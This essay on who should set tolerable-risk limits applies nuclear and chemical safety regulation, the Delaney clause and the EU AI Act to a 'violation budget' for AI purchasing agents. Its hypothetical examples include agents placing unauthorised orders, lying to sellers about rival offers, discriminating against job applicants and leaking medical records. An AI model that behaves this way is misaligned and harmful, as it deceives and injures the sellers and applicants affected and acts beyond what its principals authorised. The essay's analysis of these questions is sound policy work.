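Someone has to choose the regulator's ceiling and the disproportion factor F. In Britain, HSE proposed figures for both. People who want a political decision object that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement that experts can inform but not settle.

Suppose the purchasing company and one of its sellers agree on all the facts. Policy B earns £4 more per task than the careful policy A but commits 0.10 violations per task instead of 0.02, and each violation costs the seller £40. They may still disagree about what the company owes the seller, and therefore about whether it may use policy B. More precise measurements would not settle this, and neither would a cost-benefit analysis, because somebody must first decide whose losses count and how heavily.

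If knowledge alone does not entitle anyone to choose the number, the right to choose it needs some other basis. From here on, a decision about risk counts as legitimate to the extent that it passes four tests:

- Authority: the body that decides has a recognised right to decide for the people affected, for example because they elected it.
- Hearing: those who bear the risk can put their case beforehand, with enough information and help to do it properly, and the body answers them.
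- Reasons: the body publishes its grounds in enough detail for an outsider to dispute them.
- Revision: people can get the number changed, by a known procedure, when the evidence or public opinion changes.

For sellers, the purchasing company fails the first test, because they never gave it the right to decide for them. HSE did well at giving reasons, but its authority came only indirectly from voters.

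### Why ministers should define tolerable risk

Fingleton argues that defining "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power, so the government should make it and regulators should put it into effect. According to Fingleton, ministers had never defined these terms clearly enough, so regulators did so themselves.

Another reason to involve ministers is that they can weigh benefits that a safety regulator cannot. One reactor at Hinkley Point C should generate about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year, which by Fingleton's figures could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from burning gas. ONR cannot weigh that benefit against a slightly higher dose to a neighbour when it assesses a particular design. The government can consider it when setting the general level, and HSE wrote in 2001 that this would be "quite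 proper". A safety regulator for AI agents could similarly have the power to count unauthorised orders but not to consider whether agents make goods cheaper.

Recommendation 6 of the review would have ministers define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, communicate it to regulators and review it periodically. They would back the definition with a formal direction to ONR under the Energy Act 2013. Fingleton assigned the work to the departments for energy, defence, and work and pensions, with a deadline of June 2026.

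This would give the number clear authority and a way to be revised, but it does much less for the people exposed. The recommendation is for ministers to consider "societal demand" for what the nuclear sector produces, but it includes no procedure for asking workers or neighbours what risk they would accept in return.

### What ministers did instead

In its March 2026 response, the UK government referred the question to its independent expert panel, which was to define the terms of HSE's framework for the nuclear sector. Ministers ruled out changes to the framework, the legal dose limits and the standard estimate of radiation risk. Regulators would adopt the panel's advice "as appropriate", and the government would take further action if the result did not meet the aim of Recommendation 6.

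Fingleton had said the judgement belonged to ministers, but they passed it to experts. A panel can work out what HSE meant by "broadly acceptable", but it has no better claim than ONR to decide how much risk a neighbour should bear. The government also announced the answer it expected before the panel had been convened, by calling the public dose objective of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year "overly conservative" in the same response.

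The panel then missed its deadline. ONR was still waiting for the findings when it published its draft principles on 27 July, and Wangmo reports that the new risk definitions had not appeared by the end of September. By then Keir Starmer, who commissioned the review as prime minister, and Rachel Reeves, who pressed regulators to act on it as chancellor, had left those posts, according to World Nuclear News, and their successors inherited the promise to define tolerable risk.

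Meanwhile, ONR itself raised the level below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. The consultation paper that accompanied its draft (ONR, 2026) moved the level from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people off the site. By the standard estimate, 0.1 mSv carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of fatal cancer, five times HSE's boundary of 1 in a million, which the draft otherwise keeps. ONR explained that it had considered the likely doses around existing and modern plants and how accurately instruments can measure them. These are reasons to think the new level is workable, but they do not explain why somebody who lives next to a plant should accept five times the risk before inspectors ask for improvements. To that extent, they support Fingleton's complaint that regulators have been making the value judgement by default.

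### A limit written into law

For decades, the Netherlands has had a politically set limit on the risk from plants that handle dangerous substances. At any house, school or hospital, the yearly risk of death from a nearby plant may not exceed 1 in a million. Analysts calculate the risk for an imaginary person who stands at that spot all year without protection.

Dutch ministers adopted the figure as policy in the late 1980s. Children in their early teens had the lowest death rate of any age group, about 1 in 10,000 a year, and ministers decided that industry should add no more than 1% to that. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede and killed 23 people. The government then put the limit into a 2004 decree, which gave existing plants until 2010 to comply.

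The 1% is as much a choice as HSE's factor of ten between workers and the public, but a minister answerable to parliament made it. A homeowner who challenges a permit in court can point to the limit without proving that some further precaution was reasonable. The limit also changed what companies did, whereas HSE conceded that its ceilings rarely affected anyone. Filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas often stood close to houses, and in 2005 the industry agreed to fit its tanker lorries with heat-resistant coatings so that more of the stations could stay where they were.

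Dutch policy treats accidents that could kill many people differently. Its guide value is that an accident that kills 10 people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 no more than once in 10 million years. A local authority may approve a plan that exceeds the guide value if it justifies the decision. National politicians thus guarantee each person a minimum of protection, while local politicians are accountable for the risk of accidents that kill many people.

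The same division could work for purchasing agents. A national limit on unauthorised orders per seller would keep one small shop from receiving all the violations an agent is allowed, and each online marketplace could then decide, with its sellers, how many such orders to allow in total.

### When the government wants the benefit

The Dutch government did not apply its industrial limit to Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, which has separate, looser rules. Thousands of homes nearby face a risk of more than 1 in a million a year from crashing aircraft. The obvious objection to letting ministers set the number is that a government that badly wants an airport, a power station or an AI industry has the same motive as the company to accept more risk on other people's behalf.

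Recent American policy lends the objection some support. Brumfiel connects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan to drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with President Trump's effort to revive nuclear power for AI data centres. The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances.

In Britain, two of the three departments responsible for Recommendation 6 want more reactors, one for electricity and the other for submarines. In the Policy Brief article, Stirling and Johnstone suggest that military pressure is a less visible cause of the reforms, because sustaining the country's submarine-building base costs over £5 billion a year. Fingleton left ONR's reporting line unchanged after hearing worries that ONR would lose independence if it reported to the department that promotes nuclear power. But Recommendation 6 would let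 that department help define tolerable risk. The panel overseeing all the reforms has members from government, regulators, industry and Fingleton's taskforce, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). None of these groups is specifically responsible for representing people who live near a power station.

Lawyers have a related concern about how ministers exert their influence. The legal commentary in Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* criticises the prime minister's instruction that regulators be "active enablers of progress, while maintaining the independence of individual regulatory decisions". Those two aims can conflict, for example when an inspector rejects a design. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament in April 2026 that the chancellor had asked nuclear organisations how they would "increase their risk appetite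 within the law". A request like that can loosen practice without changing any rule that Parliament could debate.

It can do so because the law leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgement. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* points out that ONR has discretion over which conditions a nuclear site licence needs. A formal direction raises a different constitutional difficulty, because Parliament wrote the duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" and the courts interpret it. If ministers direct ONR to treat a risk as low enough, ONR may stop asking for further reductions, but the employer's duty under the 1974 Act stays the same, and ministers have to legislate to change it.

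The best reply is that informal pressure already exists, and an open decision would expose it. If ministers had to publish a number and defend it in Parliament, opponents would know what had changed and whom to blame. Ministers would also choose a general level before anyone knew which projects would benefit, and ONR would still judge each design. Politicians don't always choose the looser figure, since the Dutch limit is a hundred times stricter than the ceiling HSE proposed for the British public.

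This reply works best for dangers that voters notice. An explosion that destroys a neighbourhood makes a strict limit popular. If AI purchasing agents cost thousands of sellers £40 each, few sellers will change their vote over it, while the companies that gain have a strong incentive to lobby. An elected government may therefore have the authority to set the limit and still neglect the people who bear the risk.

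### What people put up with, and what they say they accept

One way to give the people exposed more influence is to base the limit on the risks they already accept. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, and that he could infer this balance from accident statistics. For activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity, he compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on the activity or earned from it.

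He found that people accepted risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The risk people accepted also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as valuable could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

Starr's factor of a thousand is much larger than the factor of ten that HSE later put between workers and the public. Applied loosely to the workers' ceiling of 1 in 1,000, it would have given the public a ceiling of 1 in a million, the same as the Dutch limit. But Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions. And as with HSE's death rates for workers, people may run a risk without having accepted it. For example, a seller who keeps trading on a marketplace after three unauthorised orders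 may have nowhere else to sell.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people directly how safe 30 activities and technologies should be, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. Some rated the benefits of each item and others rated the risk of dying from it. All of them then judged whether the present risk was acceptable. If they thought an item was too risky, they said how many times safer it should be, and if they thought it was safer than necessary, they said how much riskier it could become.

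The participants considered most of the risks too high. They also saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already balanced the two. The level of risk they called acceptable did rise with the benefit, but it was also higher for activities that were voluntary, familiar, well understood and under the control of the person exposed.

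These answers came from a small group in one town, and nobody who asked for safer cars had to pay for one. The study still found reasons that a death rate does not capture. Similarly, sellers might mind an unauthorised order much less if they could cancel it with one click before shipping, and a regulator who looked only at the violation rate would not discover this.

### Imposing a risk without consent

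Even a reliable survey would show only what most people accept, and a majority could vote to put the risk on other people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked for a principle to prevent this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Like HSE, he thinks adding up everyone's expected costs and benefits gives individuals too little protection.

The natural alternative, giving everyone a right not to be put at risk by others, would forbid nearly everything if taken literally, since each driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. Requiring consent would have the same result, because no driver can get permission from every pedestrian, and any one person could veto a road. Hansson also doubts that the right stops applying below some fixed probability, because even a tiny risk is objectionable if it benefits nobody.

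Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but defines when others may override it. They may expose a person to a risk only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can meet this condition because pedestrians also travel by car or bus and eat food that arrives by lorry. Each person accepts some risk from others in exchange for being allowed to impose similar risks on them.

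The purchasing example shows how demanding this is. Suppose every business buys through the agent and sells to other businesses' agents. If all of them switch from policy A to policy B, a business gains £4 on each task in which it buys but spends £2.40 correcting its own extra violations (0.08 × £30), for a net gain of £1.60. On each task in which it sells, it loses £3.20 (0.08 × £40). The switch therefore helps only businesses that buy through agents more than twice as often as they sell to them. Every task has one buyer and one seller, so the average business buys as often as it sells and ends up worse off. Policy B fails Hansson's test unless the buyers share their gains, and even then they cannot fully compensate the sellers, who lose more than the buyers gain.

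In later work with Hélène Hermansson, Hansson recommended asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. A decision is most suspect when the people who make it also benefit and the people exposed have no part in making it. Here the purchasing company decides and benefits, while the sellers are exposed and do neither.

Hansson's principle does not determine how many violations to allow, because people can disagree about whether a system is equitable and whether it works to a particular person's advantage once every indirect benefit is included. Someone still has to judge, and under the principle that person needs evidence from sellers, because only sellers know how much trouble an unauthorised order causes and what they would want in return.

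### What Britain's public inquiries gave the public

In Britain, people have more often been given a hearing than the power to decide. The Sizewell B inquiry sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985, and objectors could question the electricity board's experts at length. But the government refused to pay the objectors' costs, while the board could pass its own on to electricity customers. Layfield could only make recommendations, and ministers approved the station in 1987. In the long run, the public got better explanations, because Layfield's complaint about secrecy led HSE to publish its limits.

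HSE invited comments on those limits after 1988, and in 1999 it published its wider framework as a discussion document before finalising it in 2001. Anyone could reply on both occasions, and HSE kept its original ceilings of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 each time. It was more willing to change its position when a formal inquiry pressed it, as when it accepted Barnes's stricter figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

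ONR's 2026 consultation was open to the public for eight weeks. ONR asked respondents whether the new dose levels had introduced "more proportionate regulation at very low doses". The consultation paper lists the old and new doses side by side but does not convert them into a risk of death. A neighbour of a power station could learn that 0.02 mSv had become 0.1 mSv and still not know whether to object. Consultations of this kind suit companies and campaign groups with their own experts. To give neighbours a fair hearing, ONR would have needed at least to state the risk in plain terms and ask whether they would accept it.

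### Public involvement in limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The companies choose these actors, so the promise gives the public no right to be heard. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define thresholds. A regulator's decision would have more authority than a company's, but a regulator could still consult only experts.

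The best-known experiment in public involvement took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write the rules of behaviour that a language model learns to follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's. The organisers turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution" and trained a small model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The resulting model performed as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

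This shows that ordinary people can supply rules that a developer can use, but not that they can set a violation budget. Participants said what a model should do, but nobody asked them how often it could fail or what they would give up to make failures rarer. Anthropic also kept the final decision. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots included more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and gave them more help through briefing materials, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts. But Meta chose the questions and did not have to follow the answers.

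A similar process could work for a budget if the question were concrete enough. A marketplace might choose 100 sellers at random, pay them for their time and show them what each side loses under policies A and B. The sellers could then set a rate, or set conditions, such as automatic compensation of £40 and a limit on orders to any one shop. A regulator could give the result legal force, and publish its reasons if it departed from what the sellers decided. The process would need both the sellers' hearing and the regulator's authority.

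### Inconsistent publics

Critics reply that the public judges risk poorly. People may accept an agent that "asks permission correctly in 95% of tasks" and reject one that "spends money without permission in one task out of twenty", although both descriptions can fit the same agent. People also fear rare disasters more than common accidents that kill more people.

Some of these apparent inconsistencies are reasonable. The participants in Fischhoff and Slovic's study wanted involuntary risks to be lower than voluntary ones, and so did HSE. Someone can object more to being poisoned by a factory than to falling off a bicycle without misunderstanding the probabilities.

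Some of the public's inconsistencies about risk are real mistakes, but officials make them too. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the cost of safety and medical measures in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. If agencies had followed one consistent standard, the costs per year of life saved would have been much closer together. The public's inconsistency is a weak reason to leave everything to experts. It is a good reason to choose d by showing people the same risk in several forms and letting them discuss it before they answer, rather than by a quick opinion poll.

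### Users in every country

Deciding who should take part is harder when an AI model has users in nearly every country and its agents affect many people who have never used it. A lottery can produce a small group that roughly resembles the world's population. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on climate change picked 100 people this way to deliberate online before the UN summit in Glasgow. The participants were heard, but no government had agreed to follow their advice, and 100 people cannot consent on behalf of the whole world.

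Routine violations usually don't require a worldwide decision. Newer methods let an operator change an agent's violation budget after training, so the purchasing company could run the same agent at 0.02 in one country and 0.005 in another. When the buyer and seller are in different countries, the limit set in the seller's country should apply, because the person exposed lives and votes there. This would be a nuisance for a company that trades in fifty countries, but it already deals with fifty sets of consumer law.

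National limits protect people much less well against catastrophes. If a model helps someone create a dangerous virus, people in countries with strict limits will catch it too, so one government's choice exposes other countries' citizens. Only an agreement between governments could give those people any say. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds.

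## The case for allowing no budget at all for some violations

Developers, regulators and ministers might choose very different values of d, but some people think none of them should allow any violations of certain kinds. Suppose the purchasing agent learns to get better prices by falsely telling sellers that a rival has offered less. The company could estimate the money saved and the harm done, then set a budget for lies. Many people would object to any such budget, however small. They would also object to an allowance for rejecting job applicants because of their race, or for passing on customers' medical records.

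### What the objection could mean

People who object to any budget may believe that no benefit can justify the act. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a rule like this a "side constraint" in 1974. Someone who accepts a side constraint against lying will not tell one lie even to prevent five lies by other people. This belief supports a budget of zero directly, but few people hold it about every form of deception, since most would lie to a murderer who asked where a friend was hiding.

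Others may object that nobody can put a price on the harm. The rule of tightening the budget while λ < F × h requires a value for h in pounds, and there may be no sensible value for a lie or a loss of privacy. But that does not mean the budget should be zero. People often choose between things they cannot price, such as a better job and living near their parents. A regulator could likewise judge, without a calculation, that one false statement in a million was tolerable.

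Announcing a permitted number of violations may also lead people to see those violations as acceptable. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar in a study of ten Israeli day-care centres, published in 2000. When six of the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, late arrivals roughly doubled. They stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy.

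For a reward-maximising agent, a positive budget is almost literally permission, because the agent's violations tend to settle near the limit d whether or not anyone announces it. The worry that a budget gives permission is therefore a good reason not to train an agent with a positive budget for lies. It is a weaker reason for a company to withhold how often its agent lies, because sellers need that figure to protect themselves.

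### Why process safety gives little help

HSE could compare the risks of a chemical works and a railway because it counted deaths at both and could put a price on preventing them, but privacy violations, deception and discrimination have no such common unit.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains why these harms are hard to measure. A person whose data leaks may suffer no visible injury but still lose control over part of their life, fear future misuse or avoid things they would otherwise have done. The same interference can matter much more to one person than to another. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money.

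Courts sometimes award money for such harms. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But if a company treated €400 as the value of h and applied an ordinary cost-benefit test, it could transfer anyone's data whenever it gained more than €400. The court awarded the money as compensation for a past wrong, without giving anyone permission to repeat that wrong for the same price.

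Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them, partly by studying which rights courts have put first when two conflict. Suppose a regulator ranks leaking a medical record as worst, followed by deceiving a seller and then placing an unwanted order. If a company can afford only one safeguard, and each would prevent the same number of violations, it should protect the medical records. But the company can't tell from the ranking whether one leak is worse than ten deceptions.

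To weigh different violations against each other, the regulator needs a scale that shows how much worse one is than another, as well as which is worse. Some scholars propose a few broad categories of severity, each counting several times as much as the one below. ONR's accident scale also measures how much worse one accident is than another, but it ranks radiation doses, which instruments can measure. No instrument can show that a leak is ten times worse than a lie. Somebody would have to choose that factor, and process safety offers no evidence for choosing it.

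### Fundamental rights under the AI Act

Lawyers have traditionally asked whether someone respected or violated a right, whereas risk managers grade harm by likelihood and severity. Malgieri and Santos (2025) try to combine these approaches in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. They place interference with a right on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and argue that assessors can and should measure it.

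European law lets governments limit most rights, but Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit to be proportionate and to respect the essence of the right (ADAPT Centre, 2025). A government can therefore restrict privacy for a good enough reason, as long as it leaves the core of the right intact. This supports a budget of zero only for the gravest breaches, those that reach the core, and courts decide where the core begins.

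The AI Act adds a duty to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Act's aim as a proportionate balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of health, safety and rights. *The EU AI Act*, in the *Common Market Law Review*, warns that combining product safety with rights protection can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. One difference is that, in rights law, benefits to other people rarely make up for violating one person's right, as with the wrongly rejected student.

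The Act does ban some uses of AI outright, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* compares the bans to the region of unacceptable risk in the British framework. Even these bans have limits. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on deceptive techniques applies only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The purchasing agent's lie about a rival offer would probably not meet that test.

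Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act still puts severity before probability. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply each harm's severity by its probability and add up the results. On an invented severity scale, a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 1,000,000 then counts the same as a one-in-two chance of a harm of 2. Under what Gasiola and colleagues call a "severity-first" approach, the regulator picks out the gravest harms before considering probability. The regulator would then decide which violations are too serious to trade off before a company could argue that they are rare.

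Gasiola and colleagues would still let a very low probability move a system from the banned category to the regulated one. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses the method that makes its risk look smallest. For example, a company that collects little data may observe no harm and report a probability of zero. A legal limit of zero would strengthen the temptation to collect little data, since every violation a company discovered would put it in breach.

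### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, sets a standard of zero by prohibiting regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever its benefits. The clause also applied to some pesticide residues.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the standard became harder to meet as instruments improved. Chemists learned to detect some pesticides at a few parts per trillion, so food that had once seemed free of a chemical no longer did. A ban on all violations by an AI agent would likewise become harder to comply with whenever the company improved its monitoring.

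The clause also produced odd results, because it covered residues that became concentrated in processed food but not those on raw crops. When a grape dries into a raisin, the same quantity of pesticide makes up a larger share of its weight. Regulators could therefore weigh a residue's risks and benefits and permit it on the grape, but have to forbid it on the raisin. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* studied this conflict between the two standards.

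In 1987 the study recommended a single standard of negligible risk for all residues. The clause barred pesticides that posed a tiny risk of cancer, while regulators could approve others that posed greater risks of other illnesses. Food companies added that strict enforcement discouraged research into new pesticides that might have been safer than those already in use.

Supporters of the clause replied that people did not want carcinogenic pesticides in their food, however small the risk. When critics pointed out that many foods contain natural carcinogens, supporters answered that regulators could not easily reduce those and should therefore minimise the carcinogens they could control. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to add a carcinogen to another person's food can still support the clause despite the greater risk from other pesticides. But anyone who supported it to make food safer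 had to take that risk seriously.

In 1996 Congress adopted a new standard for pesticide residues, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", which also takes account of exposure from sources such as drinking water, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. The law did not define this standard with a number, but a House committee expected the EPA to go on treating an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million as negligible. Over 70 years, that is about 1 in 70 million a year, far below HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk of death. Regulators could keep an existing limit with up to twice the normal lifetime risk if the pesticide prevented a greater danger to consumers or a serious disruption of the food supply.

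Congress kept the Delaney clause for other food additives, where a limit of zero is easier to meet. A manufacturer can leave an ingredient out of a recipe, but a farmer who sprays a crop cannot guarantee that no trace will remain.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows welcomed the change with some regret. She wrote in a newspaper column that industry had beaten zero tolerance long before, and that it was probably just as well that the clause's "clear, brave language" would no longer deceive people about their food (Meadows, 1996). Although a published budget may encourage violations, people can be less careful than they should be when a published limit of zero isn't enforced.

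### Zero risk in court

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in the Benzene case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest level that industry could achieve without ruin.

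The court struck down the new limit. In the leading opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that a safe workplace does not have to be free of all risk. OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce. OSHA later showed this and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the requirement for evidence delayed the stricter standard by several years but did not prevent it. The judges were interpreting a particular statute, and Congress could still demand zero, as it had in the Delaney clause.

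The European Commission argued that Britain's duty to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" was too weak. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with no such qualification. It also states that safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations", whereas the British test allows employers to consider cost.

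In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's challenge to Britain's test. The Commission had accepted that even an absolute duty does not require a workplace with zero risk, and that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precaution. It mainly argued that the employer should remain responsible if an accident happened. But the court held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what else the duty demanded. Britain kept its test because the Commission had failed to prove its case, and the court did not rule that the test gives workers enough protection.

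### Forbidding an act and guaranteeing that it never happens

A duty can be absolute even though people sometimes fail to meet it, so the Commission's position need not be contradictory. The law forbids every burglary. A police force may plan for 500 burglaries next year without permitting any of them, and all the burglars would be equally guilty.

The purchasing company could treat lies in the same way, with a rule that the agent must never deceive a seller. Suppose the agent still lies in one out of every 10,000 test tasks. The company can then expect about ten lies in its next 100,000 tasks. An ordinary budget of ten would let it ignore all of them. Under the rule, each lie would be a violation, and the company would have to tell the seller, correct the false statement and pay for any loss.

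This answers much of the worry about giving permission, but the company still needs a number. It must decide whether one lie in 10,000 tasks is rare enough to use the agent at all, and at what higher rate, such as one in 100, it would switch the agent off. A company that leaves the agent running has chosen a figure, even if it refuses to discuss one because it says its rule is absolute.

### What a budget of zero does to an agent

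Setting d, the expected violation budget, to zero in training is much stricter than adopting an absolute rule. Violations can only add to the total, so the average can be zero only if the agent never commits one. A budget of zero therefore has the same effect as a ban at every step.

The agent may be unable to comply with a budget of zero. The purchasing agent could misread a manager's reply or receive a forged approval, so any purchase might be unauthorised. In the earlier example, the best available system used a payment lock, earning £13 and committing 0.01 violations per task. If d were 0.005, the agent could use that system for half of its tasks and refuse the rest, but if d were zero, it would have to refuse every task and would earn nothing.

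Moving from the payment lock to total refusal costs £13 for every 0.01 violations avoided, or £1,300 per violation. If an unauthorised order costs a seller £20, the disproportion factor F would have to be at least 65 to justify that, but HSE's highest factor is 10. £1,300 is plainly too much to spend on preventing an unwanted order for a box of pens. If the violation were helping someone make a biological weapon, £1,300 would be a very low price for preventing it, and total refusal would be right.

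The usual training method also works poorly when the budget is zero. Every violation raises the penalty λ, and nothing lowers it, because an agent cannot commit fewer than zero violations. If every purchase carries some risk, the penalty keeps growing until the agent stops buying.

Ganai and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing situations into two kinds. If some policy can avoid all future violations, their method looks for the highest reward with a budget of zero. If no policy can avoid them all, the agent minimises future violations and tries to return to safety. For example, if the purchasing agent has already placed an unauthorised order, it should cancel it and place no more.

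They found this division too strict for uncertain environments, where even the best policy may lead to a violation from a large share of situations, so they replaced it with a probability. The more likely the safest policy is to avoid every violation, the more weight the agent gives to reward. This is a practical fallback but not a side constraint. An agent that minimises the total number of violations would tell one lie now to avoid telling two later, which a strict rule against lying forbids.

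Refusing to act may not prevent every violation. An agent that does nothing tells no lies and leaks no records, but it could break a rule requiring it to warn users about dangerous products. If the warning would reveal another customer's medical history, the agent cannot obey both that rule and the rule against leaking records. Absolute rules are easier to combine when they only forbid actions, because an agent can then obey them all by doing nothing.

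A rule is also easier to keep when it covers only what the agent controls. An agent cannot ensure that a seller never forms a false belief, but it may be able to avoid saying things that its own information contradicts. If deception is defined as saying such things, honest mistakes do not count as deception and could have an ordinary budget.

### Practical elimination

Nuclear regulators have a standard that comes close to zero without requiring the impossible. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could cause a large or early release of radioactive material. A large release would require protective measures outside the site with no limit on their duration or area. An early release happens before the authorities can put the necessary protection in place.

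An operator must show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. The operator also needs suitable barriers at several stages, from preventing faults to controlling a severe accident, so a low calculated frequency is not enough on its own. These barriers should be as independent as possible, so that the failure of one does not disable the next.

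The principle does not set a threshold for "extremely unlikely", so somebody still has to judge what qualifies. But it changes what the operator has to prove, because a large benefit does not excuse a weak demonstration that the harm is extremely unlikely. ONR also accepts that a full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities, so the standard suits grave harms better than routine ones.

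For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of physical impossibility is removing the means of committing the violation. ONR's draft calls a design "inherently safe" when it eliminates a hazard instead of controlling it. Removing the means is much easier for some violations than for others.

| Violation | Can the designer remove the means? | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Buying office supplies without permission | Yes, if a person makes every payment, but this causes delays | An ordinary budget for small orders |
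| Leaking medical records | Yes, if the agent has no access to them | Practical elimination |
| Helping to make a biological weapon | Partly, by removing dangerous knowledge and blocking requests | Practical elimination, or no release |
| Deceiving a user | No, because the agent has to communicate | An absolute rule, with a failure rate at which the company withdraws the agent |
| Rejecting job applicants because of their race | Only by leaving the decision to people, who may also discriminate | An absolute rule, with checks on outcomes and a right to challenge decisions |

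Even if a company hid applicants' race from a recruitment agent, the agent could still discriminate, because names, addresses and schools can reveal race. Deception is even harder to prevent, since any agent that can tell a seller the truth can also tell a lie. The company could have a second model check each message, but if both models came from the same developer and learned from similar data, they might miss the same lies. ONR's standard would then require the company to show that the checker works when the agent fails.

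## Can an agent's violation rate be known well enough to hold it to a number?

A limit on violations protects people only if someone can check whether the agent keeps to it. The purchasing company can count unauthorised orders, because they happen every week. A chemical works may run for decades without a serious accident, so its engineers have to estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of its parts. Regulators have used such estimates since the 1970s, and researchers have compared some of them with one another and with actual accidents.

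### How engineers estimate a plant's risk

Suppose lorries deliver ammonia to a factory 20 times a year. Engineers start from a bad outcome, here ammonia escaping at the unloading hose, and work backwards to its causes in a diagram called a fault tree. Ammonia escapes if the hose breaks. It also escapes if a driver pulls away with the hose attached and the device that should hold the lorry fails. With invented failure rates, the calculation runs as follows:

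- The hose breaks in 1 in 100,000 deliveries.
- A driver pulls away in 1 in 10,000 deliveries and the device fails 1 time in 100, so both happen in 1 in a million deliveries.
- Together, these causes produce 11 escapes per million deliveries. At 20 deliveries a year, that is about one escape in 4,500 years.

An event tree then works forwards from the escape. If the shut-off valve fails 1 time in 20 and the wind blows towards the village 1 day in 5, a large cloud reaches the village about once in 450,000 years.

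The failure rates come from records of similar hoses, valves and drivers. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks for data from the plant itself, and accepts general industry figures or expert judgement only where the operator can justify them. Analysts should use their best estimates, state the uncertainties and test how much changing an assumption affects the result. If one type of accident or one feature of the plant contributes a tenth or more of the total risk, the operator should be able to explain why.

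Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the driver's mistake doesn't make the device more likely to fail. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) describes how this assumption can fail. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years and all three had to fail together. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, twelve would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled twelve of them at once. ONR expects analysts to include common causes like this, but they can include only the ones they think of.

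### Seven analyses of the same plant

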